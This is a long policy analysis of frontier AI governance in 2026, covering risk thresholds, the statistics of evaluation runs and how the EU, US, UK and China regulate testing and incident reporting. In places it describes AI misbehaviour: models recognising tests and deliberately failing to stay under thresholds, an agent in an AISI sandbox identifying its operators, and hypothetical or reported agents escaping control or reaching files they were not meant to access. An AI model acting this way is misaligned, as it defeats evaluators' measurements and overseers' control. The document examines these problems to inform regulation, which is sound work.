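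In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to promise ways to interrupt their models. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A company that can interrupt a model still needs a rule for when to do it. The four guardrails that 10 Downing Street wants in the Manchester Compact don't include a threshold either. The standards that AISI has promised to publish might include one.

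### Compute, capability and estimated risk

A training compute threshold is based on the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory government testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a threshold is easy to apply because developers can estimate the figure before training and outsiders can check it.

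But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic's proposed rules of June 2026 set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and cover only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Both thresholds are meant to identify frontier developers, and neither marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Researchers would have to establish a stable link between compute and dangerous abilities to find that point.

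The link between compute and capability may be weakening. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, considers compute a workable proxy for now but wants definitions that focus on capability. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that limits on models may achieve less as more capability gains come from outside the model.

A capability threshold refers to what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. The Seoul ministers gave the example of a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors", but they didn't define "meaningfully". It could include saving a trained chemist a week of reading, or it could be limited to helping a beginner who would otherwise have failed. Researchers would have to supply tests that reveal a model's full abilities, an account of how those abilities lead to harm, and evidence that the safeguards work.

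Companies mostly use capability thresholds in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready. A red line is stricter because it rules out an ability regardless of the safeguards. The experts in the OECD survey were more willing to demand a pause at a red line than at an ordinary capability threshold.

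A threshold for estimated risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Anthropic has drafted a US bill that would let the government block a model only if the danger was near, "foreseeable" and serious enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill defines the severity exactly but gives no probability, so a judge would have to decide whether, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance is "foreseeable".

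Regulators of aviation and nuclear power enforce specific risk thresholds, drawing on accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft and reactors fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that AI lacks such data, may fail in entirely new ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. Researchers would need to solve these problems before anyone could justify a specific threshold for AI.

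### How many test runs would settle it?

Suppose a law made developers stop once a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in at least half of attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in six of ten in May. Only the newer version appears to have reached the threshold.

Ten attempts are too few to tell whether either model's true success rate is above or below 50%. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson method, a standard formula that works for small samples, gives an interval of about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and about 31% to 83% for six, and both intervals include 50%.

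With this method, a result excludes 50% only if it differs from 50% by more than 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of attempts. For ten attempts, that is 31 points, so the result excludes 50% only if there are one or fewer successes, or nine or more.

The number of attempts AISI would need depends on how close the model's true success rate is to the line.

| True success rate | Attempts for about an even chance of a clear result | Attempts for about an 80% chance of a clear result |
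|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 47 |
| 60% | 97 | 194 |
| 55% | 385 | 783 |

This problem is fairly cheap to fix. Median runs on Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, cost $168 to $429. At that price, 194 attempts would cost between $33,000 and $83,000, which AISI can afford. Time could be a bigger problem, because AISI had only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra and would have had to make many attempts at once. But no practical number of attempts will help if a model's true rate is almost exactly 50%.

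The law would also have to say whether developers must stop when test results are uncertain. Scientists can report the interval, but legislators have to choose the rule. If developers had to stop unless tests showed a rate below 50%, they would have to stop work on both versions of Mythos Preview. If they could continue until tests showed a rate above 50%, they could keep working on both.

The 50% line is arbitrary as well. An attacker who succeeds in 30% of attempts, and can try ten times without anyone noticing, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. For a criminal with plenty of targets, even a 5% success rate might be enough.

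### What more runs can't fix

Extra attempts don't help if the testers use the model badly. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of cyber vulnerabilities. If a single agent solved 15% of an institute's tasks, the same gain would take a team to about 65%, above a 50% threshold. Users can also find better ways to organise agents after a model's release, so a model that was below the threshold at launch can cross it later without being changed.

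Models that can tell they are being tested are a more awkward problem. In April 2026, AISI reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Although AISI had taken steps to hide where the agent was, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

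AISI was studying what an agent could find out, not whether it then behaved differently. BISI's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report highlights that models can also change their behaviour in response. Suppose a model can complete an attack 60% of the time, but recognises the test in half of its attempts and then fails on purpose. Its measured success rate would be 30%, with a confidence interval of about 24% to 37% after 200 attempts, and the institute would confidently clear a model that was actually above the limit.

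Tests can also overstate the risk, because an agent that thinks it is in an exercise may attack a target it would leave alone if it believed the target was real. Testers therefore can't simply add a safety margin to every score. They have to make tests harder to recognise and compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, where dangerous abilities should rarely appear.

Even with an accurate score, a regulator can't tell how much harm to expect. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can take over AISI's Zero Energy network. Yet in November, Baker Botts noted that the incidents recently disclosed by leading labs had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Safeguards may have prevented worse harm, real networks may be better defended than AISI's, or criminals may have needed more time. These explanations would justify different thresholds.

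Evaluators can connect a score to harm by using a risk model, a theory of how the ability they measure could hurt people. According to UK AISI, members of the Network and industry representatives discussed whether evaluations should use one and left the question open. A legal threshold would need one, because otherwise legislators would have no reason to choose 50% over 20% or 80%.

Tests also go out of date faster than laws. AISI reported the first full solutions of The Last Ones in April 2026, and by December models had also solved the harder Zero Energy. A law based on The Last Ones would have relied on an outdated test within eight months. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have a similar problem with its compute figure, because the energy secretary could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Congress could instead let an agency replace tests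 and numbers by itself, which would be quicker but would give unelected officials power over some of the world's most valuable companies.

### Should governments act before the evidence is settled?

The case for waiting is that a limit based on poor evidence would probably be wrong. One respondent to the OECD's public consultation pointed out that a low compute threshold would burden too many models, while a high one would be "a decorative measure". A bad limit can also delay useful medicines or help a less careful rival take the lead.

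Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes that large American developers disclose how they test for and reduce risks, while courts deal with actual harm under existing law. It would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. The proposal would produce evidence without committing anyone to an arbitrary numerical limit on risk. But courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a model that nobody can switch off.

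The case for acting is that waiting may leave no time to respond. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that the speed of the technology compared with governments keeps her up at night. AISI's warning about the limits of current safety techniques, reported by The Straits Times, gives her worry some support. If those techniques prove inadequate for much more capable systems, a developer could build such a system before anyone knows how to make it safe.

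Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, moved towards this view during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) criticised people who had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. After his company's Mythos Preview revealed serious cyber security risks, he thought transparency laws and data collection were no longer enough. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

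Amodei's change of mind is notable because a slowdown would cost his company money. But it isn't neutral evidence, because rules for every frontier developer would also restrain Anthropic's rivals.

Better tests alone won't end this argument. Suppose a 90-day delay costs $10 billion and the disaster it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. One person may think it lowers the chance by three points and another by a tenth of a point, and nobody has the data to prove either of them wrong.

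Governments that wait for settled evidence are choosing to let developers keep releasing models in the meantime. But because the evidence is weak, governments have good reason to prefer limits they can easily reverse. A delay of a few months would do much less harm than a permanent ban if the danger turns out to be small. If the danger turns out to be large, the delay would do more good than a disclosure rule, provided developers use the time to improve their safeguards.

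Some politicians think a delay is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This red line would still need a test for when a model has become too powerful.

### Proposals for provisional thresholds

Amodei made the most detailed recent proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and could also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

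Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gives no values for these thresholds and suggests that an agency such as CAISSI, the American testing centre, set them. This would be a demanding task for an agency with such a small budget. Unless the White House lets CAISSI publish its assessments again, developers and other governments might not learn why it chose a particular value.

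In September, Amodei had also suggested checkpoints. Once a model reached a capability threshold, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before training it further or releasing it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Department of Commerce would instead have to ask a federal judge to halt a model because it was dangerous. A result as unclear as three successes in ten could hold a model back at a checkpoint but would probably not persuade a judge to stop it.

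Cyber attacks may be the best subject for a first shared threshold. Institutes can test AI models' cyber skills more directly than most other dangerous abilities. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* (The Indian Express) argues that neither Washington nor Beijing wants malicious actors to gain these skills. It suggests that common testing methods could help the two countries agree on a threshold.

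A provisional cyber threshold could require a developer to wait 60 days and strengthen its safeguards if a model, with its filters off, completed a named test in at least 100 of 200 attempts. The threshold should expire after a year unless governments renew it, which would force them to replace a test that had become too easy for models.

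## How do different jurisdictions turn the same evidence into different rules?

Governments have much the same research on frontier AI but give developers very different duties. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The US federal government only asks for such precautions, so California and New York have passed their own laws. Britain funds its AI Security Institute far more generously than Congress funds the US counterpart, CAISI, yet Britain has no frontier AI law.

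The evidence is unsettled enough to support different rules. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. But even governments that agreed about the risks could choose different rules, because some host the leading developers and others are only customers.

### Two guardrails compared

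In an independent evaluation, someone other than the developer tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. Incident reporting means telling an authority when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The table compares the main rules on both.

| Jurisdiction | Companies covered | Independent evaluation | Incident reporting | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
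| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Expected under the Code of Practice, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the Code | The Commission's AI Office | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| US federal government | Six companies that signed the White House accord | Promised, by an outside auditor or evaluator | No legal duty | The auditor and a committee of the company's board | None | 29 September 2026 |
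| California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500m revenue | Optional, but large developers must disclose their use of outside assessors | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers of similar models | Optional | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
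| Britain | Essential services, data centres and IT providers; perhaps some AI developers | Optional; AISI tests by agreement | 24 hours for a serious cyber attack | Twelve regulators | £17m or 4% of worldwide turnover in the original bill | Not yet law |
| China | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Security assessment before launch, by the provider or an outside body | 1 to 4 hours for a serious cyber incident | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | August 2023; incident deadlines November 2025 |
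| South Korea | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Optional; developers assess their own models | No fixed deadline, but developers need a system for handling incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30m won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

The rules come from the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, China's interim measures on generative AI and its cyber incident rules, and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The British row describes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gives the bill's reporting deadline, and the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* gives the number of regulators.

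The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the highest EU fine would be $600 million. A single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, and one in South Korea about $20,000. A developer might treat the last two as a business expense, though it could still lose customers after a public finding that it broke the law.

China's assessment has a different purpose from most others. Its technical requirements cover discrimination and privacy, but also content that threatens state power or "socialist values". A model could pass such an assessment even if it were able to take over a company's network.

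### The European route

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Article 55 then requires the developer to assess and reduce risks continuously, protect the model against cyber attacks and report serious incidents promptly, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* summarises. The Act also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

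These duties are too general for an engineer to follow, so the Commission organised a Code of Practice. It appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The final version came out in July 2025, about two months late.

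Under the safety chapter of the Code, a company has to:

1. Write a framework that explains how it manages severe risks.
2. Identify the risks of each model and decide in advance how much risk it will accept.
3. Test the model, normally with the help of qualified outside evaluators. It can do without them if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody suitable.
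4. Give the AI Office a report on the model and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Track serious incidents and report them by a deadline that depends on the harm.

Step 2 has the same weakness as the companies' promises in Seoul, because the developer chooses the level of risk. Step 4 partly makes up for this because the AI Office can read the developer's reasoning and challenge it, whereas the public usually sees only what the company decides to publish.

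Government-funded research probably influenced the Code, mostly through the people who wrote it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also chaired the Code's working group on technical ways to reduce risk. The Code requires every signatory to consider weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, all of which AISI studies. But several developers had already covered some of these subjects in their own policies, so the overlap is weak evidence that any particular publicly funded finding changed the text.

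Companies don't have to sign the Code, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Because of these duties, and because signing gives a company some legal certainty, the Code has more force than the Seoul commitments had.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, using powers that AISI lacks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

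Other European laws apply to the same companies. The Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). Member states can also add penalties. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that since 30 September 2026, Italy has had criminal penalties for failing to adopt the required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI. This legal category covers sensitive uses such as hiring, and it doesn't include most frontier models until someone builds them into a system for such a use.

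### The American route

The US government has relied on agreements with developers. CAISI tests models with their developers' permission, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. He seems to have been reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

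On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

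*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The White House's June order and the September accord both set up voluntary schemes, so the change seems smaller than Crowell & Moring suggest when they write that the White House "apparently went in the other direction." Responsibility for checking moved from the government to an auditor that each company finds for itself. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the signatories will meet regularly to write the standards their auditors use to judge them.

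A private check could still improve company practice, and it would be new for some developers, given how poorly the published safety frameworks scored on internal audits. But the third and fourth layers report to the company's board, and outsiders won't know what an auditor found unless the company publishes it.

More federal policy may follow. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. An order he had signed with the accord gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". Congress or an agency could later use that definition to decide which companies a rule covers.

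### Should federal law override the states?

California's law attaches a penalty to the voluntary promises that companies made in Seoul. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it. The developer writes the framework itself and can revise it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The law therefore makes it easier to penalize a developer for breaking its framework than for writing a weak one.

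New York's law is similar but gives companies less time to report incidents. Developers complain that each of the fifty states could set its own deadlines and definitions. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has offered no replacement, so overriding these laws now would leave only voluntary promises.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump then signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to replace the state laws with a national one, or a court would have to strike them down.

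The White House accord doesn't override state laws either. A developer can pay an auditor, as it promised in Washington, and also report its incidents to California, as state law requires. The case for a single national law is good if that law keeps duties at least as strong as California's, but poor if it mainly removes them, because filing two or three reports is a small inconvenience compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

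### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

Britain has left AI to the regulators of each sector, such as health or finance. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls this approach adaptable but says many regulators lack money, powers and technical expertise. It also describes an earlier government plan for a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the consultation on the bill had been delayed, and that the bill would cover "tomorrow’s models, not today’s", a scope too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

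In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the UK government still struggling to agree how far its frontier AI law should go and which risks it should address. A month earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had criticised a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which no single body coordinates regulation. The committee was mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and redress, which a frontier AI law focused on cyber attacks and biological weapons would hardly address.

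Britain also depends on foreign models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) points out that the country has no general-purpose developer of its own and argues that regulation would delay access to the best models. It cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

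These figures are weaker evidence against a frontier law than they look. Britain had no such law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as privacy rules or a company's decision to launch at home first. If those causes affect the EU equally, the AI Act accounts for at most 4 percentage points, and the EU's other digital laws could account for some of those. A delay can also be useful if the developer spends it fixing a problem.

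AISI's success may have made a law seem less urgent, since developers usually let it test their models without one. But in November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* said frontier models were moving faster than "our ability to manage the risks". According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers assured the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company applies its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them.

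The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training or tests, and delay or ban a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable using evidence from AISI, and the regulator would enforce their decisions. This division of labour is sensible because engineers at the companies AISI tests might tell it less if it also had to punish their employers.

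The committee's proposal isn't government policy. When Burnham called for international guardrails on 30 November, the government cited the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had introduced a year earlier, as domestic protection.

### What the British cyber bill would do

The UK government brought AI into its cyber bill late. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office promised, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to explore adding protection against systems that evade human oversight and to look at how organisations could report near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment, and further regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

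Smith and Miller disagree about the new clause's reach. Smith thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that don't cooperate. A developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" if, say, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after the "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. Miller sells security for AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but he reports that when an MP asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to the MP.

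Both may be right, because how ministers use the power will depend on later regulations. Either way, the clause is built around an attack on a service such as a hospital or power company, and it doesn't require every frontier developer to have a model tested before release. Reporting near misses would also remain voluntary, Miller says, although they can warn a regulator before serious harm occurs.

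The British government rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, TechRadar reports. Ministers argued that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home wouldn't stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. This objection, though fair for a national off switch, is a poor one against compulsory testing or reporting, which the EU already requires of American companies that sell in its market. Britain's market is smaller, so a developer might be more willing to leave, but EU rules have already made developers prepare much of the same paperwork.

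### How a technical standard becomes a rule

A law can say that an evaluation must be sound and leave the method to a technical standard. At the international level, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two standards organisations, writes those for AI. A typical standard goes through these stages:

1. A member proposes the subject. National standards bodies vote on it, and enough of them must offer experts.
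2. A working group writes a draft and revises it until the experts broadly agree.
3. The whole committee comments on the draft.
4. National bodies vote on a public draft, usually over 12 weeks.
5. If the text needs further technical changes, they vote once more on a final version. Otherwise ISO and IEC publish it.

Developing a standard normally takes 18 months to three years. NIST wants to shorten the early stages with its "zero drafts". It collects public comments, writes a first text and offers it to a standards body, which would otherwise have to write its own. The first subjects include the documentation of models and data, and the testing of AI systems. A zero draft has no special authority, and the standards committee can rewrite all of it.

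The organisations don't pay the experts. Their employers usually cover salary and travel, which favours large companies. A developer can send several engineers to every meeting, while a charity may struggle to send one person to half of them. The EU subsidises groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but it can't match what the industry spends.

The European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in support of a law. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. A company can use another method, but it must then prove that the method is good enough.

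The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act when the work began, and the committees had to cover risks to fundamental rights, an unfamiliar subject for engineers who usually write product standards. They also needed agreement among experts from many countries, most of whom had other jobs. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let some drafts skip the final vote. EU lawmakers later postponed the duties for high-risk AI, partly because companies didn't have the standards they needed to comply.

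The delayed standards mainly cover high-risk systems. Developers of frontier models can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard exists. That may be an advantage, since a particular test can go out of date long before a standard that takes three years to write is finished. Standards are better suited to longer-lasting methods, such as how to record a test and report its uncertainty. The Network's guidance for evaluators already covers these methods for simpler tests.

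### One incident, five clocks

Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* explains that the laws that apply to an AI agent depend on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. Suppose an American developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that one of its agents has escaped its control and broken into hospital computers in Dublin and Leeds, injuring a patient. The deadlines would be roughly as follows.

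| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | The Leeds hospital or its IT provider | A British regulator | The cyber bill is in force by then |
| Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | The developer | The EU's reporting platform for product security | The incident seriously affects the security of a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Wednesday 3 to Saturday 6 February | The developer | The EU AI Office | Two days if the hospital suffers serious and irreversible disruption, five for a serious cyber breach |
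| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | The developer | New York | The incident meets the state's definition |
| Tuesday 16 February | The developer | California | 15 days, because the loss of control caused an injury |

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later, according to Mondaq. No federal law on frontier AI would require the company to report to the US government, even though it is American.

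Differences in definitions cause more trouble than differences in dates. California would probably not require a report of a loss-of-control incident in which nobody was hurt, because its definition of such an incident includes death or bodily injury. The European AI Office would still want a report if the incident involved a serious cyber breach. A regulator in Sacramento could therefore conclude from its own records that frontier models are safer than the records in Brussels suggest.

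A sensible developer would prepare one factual report within 24 hours, send it to every regulator and correct the report as it learned more. But its lawyers may advise it to tell each regulator only what that regulator's law requires, because an early admission in one country can become evidence in a lawsuit in another.

### Where one test report could be enough

Independent evaluation is easier to share than incident reporting, because a test doesn't depend on where harm occurred. If AISI tests a model's cyber skills before release, the developer could probably use the findings in its report to the EU AI Office, describe them in its California disclosures, and give them to the auditor it appointed under the White House accord. None of these schemes requires the developer to use a particular laboratory.

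The report wouldn't fully satisfy any of them, because each needs to know something different. AISI often switches off a model's filters to find out what the model can do. The accord's auditor has to find out whether the filters and monitoring work. The AI Office wants to know whether the risk that remains with the safeguards on is acceptable. A regulator who mistook a capability result for a measure of remaining risk could block a well-protected model, or approve one whose safeguards nobody had tried to defeat.

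Secrecy is another obstacle. AISI gives its detailed findings to the developer in private, and the developer may not want a foreign regulator to see them. The model may also have changed between testing and release. And a regulator that relies on another country's institute needs some assurance that the institute is competent and free to report bad news. That assurance is hard to give for CAISI while the White House stops it from publishing.

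The EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories, after years of checking that their inspectors work to comparable standards, but they still decide separately which drugs to approve. AI regulators could likewise accept a common record of the model version, tools, number of attempts, safeguards and results, and each could apply its own limit.

California's AI law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict, but the federal government has not yet written one.

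## Can the United States, China and other states agree on common guardrails?

The United States and China will probably agree to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and may agree with other countries on how to test models. A shared limit on what developers can build is much less likely. In the same week of November 2026, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) and announced "joint guardrails" with China (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His administration seems to object less to guardrails than to rules that many countries write together.

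Governments are discussing guardrails in several places at once:

| Process | Who takes part | What its supporters want | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, at Britain's suggestion | Human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, public benefit | Miami, December 2026; Manchester, November 2027 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Exchanges on risks and benefits; prompt warnings of serious incidents | Trump and Xi may meet in Miami |
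| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, shared incident reports | None set |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders | Compulsory testing before release; perhaps a new international institution | None set |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Coordination between countries | UN plenary, 15 December 2026; dialogue, May 2027 |

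### What Britain wants from the G20

Prime Minister Burnham wants the G20 to agree on four guardrails. As 10 Downing Street describes them, the first is that AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

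The United States and China have already accepted some of these guardrails in some form, and no government opposes the goal of public benefit. In November, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. In the White House accord, six American companies promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator.

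Britain can probably get the G20 to sign a general statement. It will be harder to agree on a text that specifies the tests, who will run them and what happens after a bad result.

AISI's promised standards could fill in some of this. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes them as proposed technical standards that AISI would publish for discussion before the Miami summit on 14 December. AISI does not appear to have published them by 4 December. Even if it meets the deadline, delegates will have only a few days to read them, so in Miami they can at best start a discussion that continues through Britain's presidency. The standards would add the most if they covered AI agents and attacks on safeguards, which the Network's guidance for evaluators leaves out.

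*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports that an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 found no language of races or rivalry in passages on AI governance. Turobov takes this as evidence that the G20 has kept AI separate from its members' other disputes. But governments can use polite language without committing to anything, and the AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019 are not binding.

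The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States or China could block or weaken a compact. But the other members can proceed without a country that boycotts, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025 when they adopted a declaration without the United States. Britain seems to be keeping a similar option open. The National reports that Britain wants its presidency to produce a regulatory "coalition of the willing".

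### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council said it would be in November.

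Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by early December. Around 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He still "expected" them to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, in a meeting of about an hour that also covered trade and Iran. The two governments could count this as the promised exchange, but it could not replace a meeting of specialists.

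The Shenzhen meeting produced one specific commitment. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that the commitment is not in any written statement from the talks. Nobody has published a definition of a "major" action.

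The incident channel may be more useful. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a government health statistics website, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation if Chinese officials believed the caller.

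This works only if the US government knows about the incident, and no federal law on frontier AI requires American developers to report one. The government could therefore learn of an escape from the press or from the Chinese government. The channel would be more reliable if Congress required such reports.

### What each government says

Trump's position leaves more room for agreement than his slogans suggest. He called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen but added that "we have to be careful". He later said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. Bessent wants American companies to stay ahead and says Chinese models are "dangerous", but he insists that human control of weapons has nothing to do with competition. Burnham has also announced a partnership between Britain and the United States to use AI to protect critical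 infrastructure, according to *Andy Burnhamas*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper klaipeda.diena.lt.

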